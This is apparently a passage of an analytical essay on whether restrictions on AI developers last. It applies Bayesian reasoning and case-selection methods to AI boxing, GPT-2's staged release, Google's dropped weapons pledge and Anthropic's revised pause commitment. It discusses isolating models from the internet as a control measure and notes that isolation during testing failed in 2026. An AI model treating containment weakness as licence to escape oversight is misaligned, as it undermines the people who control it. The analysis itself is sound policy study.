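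People who propose rules can produce the same misleading record by proposing only what they expect others to accept. Bachrach and Baratz explain this with the political scientist Carl Friedrich's "rule of anticipated reactions." A president who sends Congress only bills that most members will like may see every one pass, but this does not show that he has power over Congress. Similarly, if safety advocates ask AI companies only for what the companies will readily accept, they will see high rates of adoption and few retreats, even if the pressure against restrictions is overwhelming.

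So it would be wrong to dismiss boxing just because nobody adopted it. But the argument is weakened by the fact that a high enough cost would defeat a restriction even under moderate pressure. If isolation would destroy nearly all of a product's value, almost any company would refuse it. If the probability of refusal under M rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the likelihood ratio falls from 3.2 to 1.06, and durability stays at about 45%. Refusing a loss that large is almost no evidence about whether a company would give up 2% of its revenue.

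Boxing is as informative as case C only if its burden was heavy enough for developers to refuse but light enough that they would usually have accepted it under moderate pressure. A full box was probably far too burdensome for a mass-market product, but an offline chatbot could still attract users, as ChatGPT did at first. The argument is therefore stronger for the decision to add a browser than for boxing as a whole.

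The most worrying observation would be companies refusing a restriction that they agreed was useful and could easily adopt. Isolation during testing is fairly easy to adopt, and several developers accepted it.

### Documents that would move boxing into case C

The same behaviour can have different causes. Bachrach and Baratz imagine an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt, and the man halts. He may have feared the gun, or he may be a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries and would have stopped for an unarmed one too. Likewise, we need evidence of developers' reasons to learn whether cost stopped them from boxing their models.

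Four kinds of document would help, especially if they all concerned the same decision:

- a dated proposal to isolate a particular released model, detailed enough for engineers to carry out;
- an estimate of the customers or revenue that the company would lose;
- a statement from the people in charge that isolation would make the model safer, and that the model was already dangerous enough to justify it;
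- a record that they refused because of the cost, and did not believe that other safeguards made isolation unnecessary.

The last two matter most because they rule out the other explanations for non-adoption. An estimate of lost revenue alone would show that someone had considered the cost, but the company might have rejected boxing anyway because it thought it was useless.

Such documents could come out through a lawsuit, a legislative inquiry or former employees. Without them, a pattern of behaviour might be enough. Bachrach and Baratz point out that courts infer intent from what people do, and think political scientists can do the same. If a company had tried offline versions of several products and connected each one as soon as sales disappointed, we could reasonably infer that cost was the reason.

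Public explanations deserve less weight. Fairfield and Charman discuss John Howard's Australian government, which resisted ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, and pointed out that the United States was not taking part. This fits the theory that countries hold back because they fear others will benefit without contributing. But a pro-business government that opposed the treaty for domestic reasons could have used the same excuse, so Fairfield and Charman thought the statement favoured the theory only weakly to moderately. They gave much more weight to a new Labor government's decision to ratify the treaty in 2007, although the United States was still not taking part.

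A developer's public statement that boxes do not work would be weak evidence of why it had not used one, because a company worried about sales would also have reason to say that. An internal admission that it decided against boxing because of cost would be more believable, since it would embarrass the company.

Another difficulty is that people may never have written a proposal. *Nondecisions and Power* argues that Bachrach and Baratz's approach "fails to differentiate" between nondecisions that result from covert control and those that result from a more general bias in a community. If an executive quietly told staff to stop working on isolation because it would hurt sales, that would be covert control, and close to case C. If nobody at the company had thought of isolating a chatbot, the company would not have rejected the idea, on cost or any other ground.

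If anything, what developers have published is evidence against case C. OpenAI's researchers justified WebGPT's web access by arguing that the risk was very low, though this too was a public explanation.

The case A figures already allow for the possibility that cost was decisive, along with the other possible causes. Someone who switched to the case C figures because they strongly suspect cost was the reason would count that suspicion twice. Only new evidence about why boxing was not adopted would justify a larger change.

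### The forecast that developers would isolate AI unprompted

The same fact is much stronger evidence against the forecast, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to sceptics, that developers would voluntarily isolate advanced AI. If the forecast was sound, finding no developer boxing its models would be very surprising, with a probability of, say, 0.05. If it was unsound, the probability might be 0.9. The likelihood ratio is then 18 to 1 against the forecast, which would lower a 50% prior probability that it was sound to about 5%.

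On Kass and Raftery's scale, 18 is near the top of the "positive" range. It counts as "strong" on an older scale by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which they also reproduce.

The ratio is so much larger than 1.36 because the forecast was about adoption, which is the stage we observed. To say anything about durability, we have to reason from non-adoption to the pressure that may have caused it, and then from that pressure to what would happen to a different restriction, losing information at each step. Someone who concludes from how badly the forecast failed that restrictions on AI do not last is treating evidence with a ratio of 1.36 as though its ratio were 18.

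Somebody could still defend the forecast by saying that it concerned far more capable systems, though this defence has become harder to make as models have grown more capable. If the forecast did concern such systems, the probability of seeing no boxing if it was sound might be 0.6 instead of 0.05. The ratio would then be only 1.5, and the forecast would still have a 40% chance of being right.

### Many developers, few independent observations

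OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and others all released connected models, so it may seem unfair to count boxing as only one non-adoption. Counting each developer separately would make the evidence look much stronger. Five independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.36, would have a combined ratio of about 4.6 (1.36 to the fifth power). Durability would fall to about 35%, lower than in case B, in which a developer adopted boxing and then quickly dropped it. Ten observations would lower it to about 31%, close to the lowest value the example allows.

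We can multiply the ratios like this only if the developers' decisions were independent of each other once we account for how strong the pressure was. If five passengers miss a connecting flight because their first plane was late, that is one piece of evidence about the airline's punctuality, and a sixth passenger from the same plane would not strengthen it.

AI developers competed for the same customers, so once one offered a model connected to the web, the others had more reason to do so. They could also read the same arguments that boxing would fail. Microsoft's Bing chatbot and OpenAI's ChatGPT even used the same model, GPT-4, so we can hardly count their connections to the web in early 2023 as independent evidence.

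We should judge how surprising each further decision was, given the decisions before it. Suppose that once the first developer has connected its models, each of the others does the same with probability 0.99 under H and 0.95 under M. Each of those later decisions then contributes a ratio of only 1.04. Together, the five developers give a ratio of about 1.6 instead of 4.6, and durability falls to about 42%, barely below the 43% we got from treating the whole industry as one case.

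These probabilities are as illustrative as the others, and a critic could argue that the developers were less alike than they imply. Evidence from a developer with no commercial product would be more nearly independent, because that developer would not face the same competition for customers. If it too gave its most capable models free access to the internet, we would learn that developers may leave their models unboxed even without commercial pressure. A decision made under new conditions, such as a response to the scientists' October 2026 request for isolation, would also add some evidence.

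Dependence between companies' decisions also reduces what we can learn when they adopt restrictions. If five companies adopt the same safety practice within a month of a scandal, we should not count them as five independent signs that developers accept restrictions.

### What carries over to law

The boxing case is more useful for estimating whether a legislature will enact a restriction than how long an enacted one will last. Companies that would lose money by isolating their products would probably also lobby against a law requiring isolation, so the fact that they haven't isolated them voluntarily is some evidence of the opposition a bill would face.

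In case A of the example, developers adopt a restriction like boxing with probability 0.05 under H and 0.30 under M, which gives a starting estimate of 17.5%. After we learn that they did not adopt boxing, the chance that they will adopt another such restriction falls to about 16%. That is a drop of about a tenth, compared with about a twentieth for the estimate of durability. The gap is wider in case C, where the chance of adoption falls by almost half, from about 38% to 21%, and the estimate of durability falls by about a sixth.

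A law also changes the conditions that made voluntary boxing unattractive, because it can bind a company's rivals too. If developers rejected boxing mainly because each would have been at a disadvantage if it acted alone, that reason largely disappears once a law covers all of them. If they rejected it because the whole industry would earn less, the reason remains, and they will keep lobbying against the law after it passes. But its opponents would need a majority to repeal it, and enough public attention to get one, whereas a company can quickly drop its own policy.

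Enactment is also evidence about how strong that opposition is. Suppose we have already raised H to 58% because of boxing, and a legislature then enacts an equally costly restriction despite the industry's objections. Using the same probabilities, 0.05 under H and 0.30 under M, the probability of H falls to about 18%. The estimate of durability rises to 54%, higher than before we considered boxing. The passage of a law is therefore more informative about whether it will last than the non-adoption of boxing is, and a prediction of collapse that cites only boxing leaves this evidence out.

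There are two exceptions. A legislature may act just after a disaster, when the industry is unusually weak, and the pressure may return once the public has lost interest. The law may also require very little. Downs and colleagues found that governments often agree to treaties that require only what they would have done anyway, and a law like that could pass easily even if the pressure against real restrictions were overwhelming.

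Companies can also weaken a law without getting it repealed. They may win exemptions or persuade a government to cut the enforcement budget, so that the law remains in force but no longer changes what anyone does. Raustiala's whaling quotas were roughly like this for years. If a law required isolation, one could judge whether it had been weakened by how many models were exempt and how often inspectors checked the rest. A national law would also leave foreign developers free to sell connected models abroad, and perhaps domestically if enforcement were poor. That would restore some of the competition the law was meant to remove.

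## Which restrictions belong in the count

One non-adoption is only weak evidence about other restrictions on AI, so anyone who wants to show that such restrictions do not last will look for more cases. They will easily find that Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons and that Anthropic dropped a promise to pause. Adding boxing makes three failures out of three, but how much this proves depends on how they chose the cases.

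### Choosing cases by how they ended

Political scientists who want to explain revolutions usually study revolutions. Geddes (1990) showed in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* that picking cases by their outcome in this way can produce a false explanation.

Her first example is economic growth. Scholars trying to explain why some developing countries had grown so fast most often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, governments tightly controlled workers and prevented most protest during the years of fastest growth. Many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow, and they had plausible reasons, such as that a disciplined workforce might attract foreign investors.

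Geddes objected that these scholars knew what the fast-growing countries had in common, but not whether slow-growing countries had it too. She scored a much larger group of developing countries on labour repression, from 1 (unions were free and strikes were legal and fairly common) to 4 (the government banned or completely controlled unions, or violence against workers was severe). She then compared the scores with each country's growth per person between 1960 and 1982. The pattern that had seemed obvious in five success stories did not appear in the larger group. Differences in repression accounted for only 7% of the differences in growth, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly, if anything. She did not claim to have disproved the theory, since a more elaborate test might still find an effect.

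Researchers can select cases by outcome without meaning to. When Geddes looked only at East Asian countries, repression seemed to account for 56% of the differences in growth. A specialist in the region might choose those countries just because they were familiar, but they were growing unusually fast, so the sample would be close to one selected for high growth.

Fame can distort a list of AI restrictions in the same way. Boxing is famous partly because developers connected their models to the internet after people had warned against letting an AI out. By Tegmark's account, the industry violated all four rules on his "Don't-do-list". He was arguing that developers had not taken the necessary precautions, so he had no reason to list advice they had followed. Isolation during testing became international news in July 2026 because it had failed. If it had kept working, few people outside the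 companies would have had reason to discuss it.

AI companies compete in almost everything they do, so commercial pressure will be found behind nearly every failed restriction. It was also present when OpenAI ran ChatGPT's code in an environment with no internet access, and when Anthropic made offline cyber tests its default. A collection of failures therefore can't show whether commercial pressure destroys restrictions. To learn that, we would have to score restrictions by how much they cost a company, as Geddes scored countries, and include the ones that companies kept.

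Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, discuss why this bias should concern even researchers who don't want to generalise. Someone who wants to explain only the boxing case still needs a comparison, because without one they can't tell whether commercial pressure caused the non-adoption or was merely present.

Geddes thought that studies of a few chosen cases are good for showing how something came about and suggesting causes, but that they cannot test the theories they suggest. The boxing case, for example, suggests that developers resist a restriction in proportion to the burden it places on them. Testing that idea requires other cases.

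### Restraint that leaves little trace

A second bias makes restrictions look weaker than they are, because people tend not to notice technologies that nobody built. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas describes dozens of technologies that governments or companies delayed, abandoned or never pursued. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered.

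Maas thinks this list may be an underestimate, since it includes only publicly documented cases. When a government quietly decides against a weapon, it may leave no record, and later generations may not know that anyone considered it. Failures of arms control are much easier to remember. People also discount restraint by assuming that a technology nobody built would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if they had thought it might.

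One of his examples bears on whether unwritten rules can bind AI developers. For centuries, people in England did not pursue mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A restriction can therefore last a long time without a written rule, as long as the people concerned believe in it. Such a case would be hard to find by searching for laws, and an equally informal restraint among AI companies would be hard to find by searching their policies.

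Maas wrote in an online comment that his longer list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis. Some may not be cases of restraint. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States to a preference for petrol cars, which people saw as more masculine and better suited to touring. But the limits of early batteries could explain much of that decline, and if they do, buyers were choosing the better product.

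The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not have directly affected them. This excludes technologies that did not work or that nobody could have profited from.

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger:

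- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet artificially could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of the cost. The countries with the most to gain have not pursued it, and climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented research.
- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
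- **Human challenge trials.** Researchers could have tested covid vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers, which might have saved thousands of lives. Nobody ran such a trial for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

Strong social norms seem to have mattered in all three cases, especially where regulators could enforce them. A drug company that violated medical ethics by infecting volunteers would have risked its standing and perhaps its survival.

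Korzekwa's main doubt is whether companies had much to gain in these cases. A vaccine that arrives a month earlier is worth a great deal to the public, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from it. If no company could have captured most of the value, these cases tell us less about whether restrictions can withstand a strong commercial motive. He expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Maas similarly cautions that states and companies have found it easier to abandon technologies that took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way, whereas AI companies can sell each model while developing the next.

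Geddes's objection also applies to both collections, but in the opposite direction. They contain only cases of restraint, or candidates for it, so they cannot show how often restraint succeeds. A list of 160 forgone technologies would be impressive if there had been 200 dangerous and tempting ones, but much less so if there had been 5,000. The two projects do show that restraint against a strong incentive is possible, and that anyone estimating its frequency from memory will probably guess too low.

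### Whether developers could have adopted boxing

A fair count has to include some restrictions that nobody adopted, but not all of them. For example, no developer has promised to release models only on Tuesdays, and that shouldn't count as a failure of AI policy.

*The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) proposes that researchers include a "negative case", where the event under study did not happen, only if the event was possible. Someone studying why some towns escape flooding can learn from a dry town beside a river, but not from one on top of a mountain. *Appendix F*, a discussion of case selection in a book on state intervention, quotes Mahoney and Goertz as calling cases where the event was impossible "uninformative and hence irrelevant observations".

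Possibility often comes in degrees, which makes the principle hard to apply. Mahoney and Goertz tell researchers to choose a threshold for each cause and defend it. *Appendix F* objects that any such choice is subjective. It tests two thresholds, the median and the average of each variable, and finds that either one rules out only a negligible number of cases. It instead keeps the principle's basic idea and chooses negative cases from circumstances that closely resemble those in which the event occurred.

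Whether boxing passes this test depends on what we want to know. If we want to know how often developers adopt proposed restrictions, boxing counts as a negative case only if developers could have adopted it. For most of the period in which people wrote about boxing, developers had no powerful general-purpose model in public use to isolate, so we can learn almost nothing from the years before about 2020.

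Whether boxing belongs in the count depends on the kind of box. A company could not have put a trained gatekeeper in charge of every conversation with a product that millions of people used. But it could have withheld a live connection to the web, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT for four months. This lighter restriction also closely resembles one that developers did adopt, since the same companies ran tests offline with the same technology. We should therefore count connecting chatbots to the web as a real case of non-adoption. The full box, with a gatekeeper, is a doubtful case for a mass-market product, though a company could have adopted it by selling to a few customers under supervision.

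Boxing belongs in the count even though, as Lone Pine complains, nobody had asked for it. The lack of demand made adoption unlikely, but a cautious company could have isolated its models without being asked. The possibility principle excludes restrictions that could not have been adopted, and it would be useless if it also excluded all the improbable ones.

If the count measures how long restrictions last once adopted, it should exclude boxing, which was never adopted, just as a divorce rate excludes people who never married.

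Suppose that people propose 100 restrictions, developers adopt 20 of them, and 15 are still in force five years later. Somebody could truthfully report that 85% of the proposed restrictions are not in force. That figure is useful to a campaigner deciding whether to propose another restriction. It would badly mislead a legislator who wants to know whether a restriction will last after it passes, because 80 of those 85 were never adopted, and 75% of the adopted restrictions lasted.

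The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, like boxing, is a proposal that has not been adopted, so nobody can cite it as a rule that failed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September 2026, and Congress could still pass it, so it does not yet count as a non-adoption. If it lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will belong in a count of how often legislators adopt proposed restrictions. It will be a clearer case than boxing because it has a text, named sponsors and a body with the power to accept or reject it. Its lapse would still not show how long such a law would last.

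### Four written restrictions

To measure how long restrictions last, we need a test for inclusion that does not depend on how they ended. A strict test would include only restrictions that a named developer published as limits on its own models. This leaves out boxing, the bill in Congress and any unwritten norm that Tegmark had in mind. It also leaves out restraint that companies practise in private, which is a real loss, but it ensures that every entry has a date and wording that anyone can check.

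We also need to separate restrictions that companies dropped from those that ended as planned. A restriction ended as planned if the company said beforehand when or how it would end, and it then ended that way. For example, a road closure for repairs has failed if the council reopens the road halfway through because drivers complain, but not if it reopens the road when the work is done.

**OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2.** In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes this to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. The company published a much smaller version and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, but set no end date for the restriction.

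In May OpenAI described the plan as a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. In August it released the third of four versions and said in its six-month follow-up that it expected to release the largest in a few months, unless research partners' findings or misuse of the third version changed its mind. It released the largest on 5 November 2019, the day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019).

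One of OpenAI's partners showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Another found that people rated the largest version's text only slightly more credible than the next largest's, at 6.91 versus 6.72 out of 10. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

The restriction on GPT-2 ended as planned, although OpenAI worked out the plan after the restriction had begun. Other developers released larger models in the autumn, which gave OpenAI a good excuse to finish early, but OpenAI says it kept to its schedule to provide a test case of a full staged release. This suggests that OpenAI was not giving way to competition, even though by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

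**Google's pledge on weapons.** Google published a set of AI principles on 7 June 2018. Thousands of its employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and dozens had resigned, as reported by Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. In the principles, Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

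- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates international norms;
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights.

The pledge still allowed some military work. Google said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

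On 4 February 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google had removed the section on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Google's post announcing the new principles, *Responsible AI*, did not mention the old pledge. It described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share their values should work together to support national security. Google also promised to stay consistent with international law and human rights and to weigh benefits against risks, so parts of the first and fourth items survive in a softer form. A year later, Google (2026) reported that the updated principles still guided its work.

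Google had set no date or condition for ending the pledge. It said in 2018 that it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned, but that reservation is general enough to cover any change. Ending the pledge after six years and eight months therefore counts as dropping a restriction, and the reasons Google gave are close to the geopolitical pressure that Tegmark described. This is stronger evidence about how long restrictions last than the non-adoption of boxing.

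**Anthropic's commitment to pause.** On 19 September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it called a "public commitment to a concrete framework" (Anthropic 2023). The policy set out levels of safeguards that would become stricter as models became more dangerous. Its central promise was to "pause the scaling" of Anthropic's models or delay releasing them whenever the company could not meet the safety procedures for the next level (Anthropic, *Responsible Capability Scaling*). The promise applied whatever Anthropic's competitors did. GovAI, an outside research group, gives the same account of the original policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

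Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The main argument is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

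Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly and come to care more about competitiveness. A single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. The company said it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

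Some of the promise remains, conditionally. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, it will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it can match them. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition applies. The version of 8 July 2026, the fourth revision since February, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

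Anthropic's promise to pause regardless of competitors counts as dropped, after two years and five months. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, so a defender could say that it revised the policy as intended, but the promise had no planned end and is gone. Anthropic had put the third level of safeguards into effect in May 2025, and it says the burden was reasonable. It kept those safeguards but withdrew the promise before reaching the higher levels, where it expected the burden to be much greater. We therefore don't know what it would have done if the policy had actually required a pause.

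**Anthropic's limits on Mythos.** Anthropic has restricted who can use its Mythos models since April 2026, at first because it thought no existing safeguards were adequate. In November 2026 it still offered the newest version, Mythos 5.2, only to cybersecurity or biomedical research organisations that applied for it.

This restriction remains in force, though its scope has changed. Anthropic withheld the model because it lacked safeguards, so releasing Fable, the public version with safeguards, is closer to meeting a condition than to abandoning the restriction. However, Anthropic itself decided that the safeguards were good enough. The US government also ordered limits on access to Mythos 5 for a time, so the record reflects government orders as well as Anthropic's own choices.

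| Restriction | In force | Reason for adopting it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | Misuse, such as fake news and spam | Ended as planned |
| Google will not build AI for weapons | June 2018 to February 2025 | Responsibility as a leading AI company, after staff protests | Dropped |
| Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall behind | September 2023 to February 2026 | Catastrophic risks from more capable models | Dropped; conditional commitments remain |
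| Anthropic limits access to Mythos | Since April 2026 | Safeguards that it thought inadequate | In force |

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a temporary suspension of live web access in its internal evaluations, which would be a fifth entry. If the company restores access once the promised safeguards are in place, the suspension will have ended as planned.

### Why four cases give no failure rate

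Developers dropped two of the four restrictions, which suggests a failure rate of 50%. If we leave out GPT-2, because OpenAI never meant that restriction to last, the rate is 67%. Neither figure is a reliable estimate. Even if the three remaining cases were a random sample from a large number of restrictions, two failures out of three would be compatible with a true failure rate between about 9% and 99%, at 95% confidence.

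These percentages also ignore how long each restriction has been in force. Google's pledge would pass a five-year test but fail a ten-year one. The Mythos limits have lasted about eight months, so they could not yet pass either test. A better measure is how many restrictions companies drop per year in force. The four restrictions add up to about ten and a half years, and companies dropped two of them, or roughly one for every five years. But two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Assuming for simplicity that the risk is constant and the cases are independent, the true rate could be anywhere from one every 43 years to one every 17 months.

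The date of the count also matters, as another of Geddes's examples shows. The economist Albert Hirschman studied inflation in Chile up to 1961. It had fallen from 33% in 1959 to 5%, then risen to 10%, and he argued that competing groups eventually learn that pushing up prices is futile. The low inflation did not last, and Geddes attributed it to the policies of one conservative government. A count of AI restrictions at the end of January 2025 would have shown that OpenAI had completed its staged release and that Google and Anthropic were keeping their promises. Thirteen months later, Google and Anthropic had both dropped those promises. The reasons they gave suggest that the pressure may have grown in between, but two decisions are not enough to establish a trend.

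A larger problem is that these four cases aren't a random sample. They are all well known, two of them largely because a company broke a promise. Many less famous restrictions would pass the same test for inclusion. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's first one within months of it. Companies' terms of use also forbid many uses of their models, and these restrictions rarely make news while they stay in force.

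The GPT-2 episode produced several restrictions that few people now remember. In its six-month follow-up, OpenAI reported that Hugging Face had decided not to release its large version of the model, that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had withheld the larger versions of a similar system called GROVER, and that AI21 Labs had released only a smaller version of its text generator. Each would need checking for a written commitment and for what happened later. They could easily outnumber the four in the table.

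The failure rate also depends on whether one counts whole documents or separate promises. Google's pledge had four parts, and two of them survive in a softer form. Anthropic's policy contained commitments on testing, security and governance as well as the promise to pause, and many of those commitments remain in some form.

To make a usable count, researchers would start from a fixed list of developers and collect every safety commitment each had published by a certain date. They would split these commitments into separate promises, record how burdensome each was to keep, and check all of them after the same number of years. They would have to work from the published commitments because searching news reports would mostly turn up promises that companies broke.
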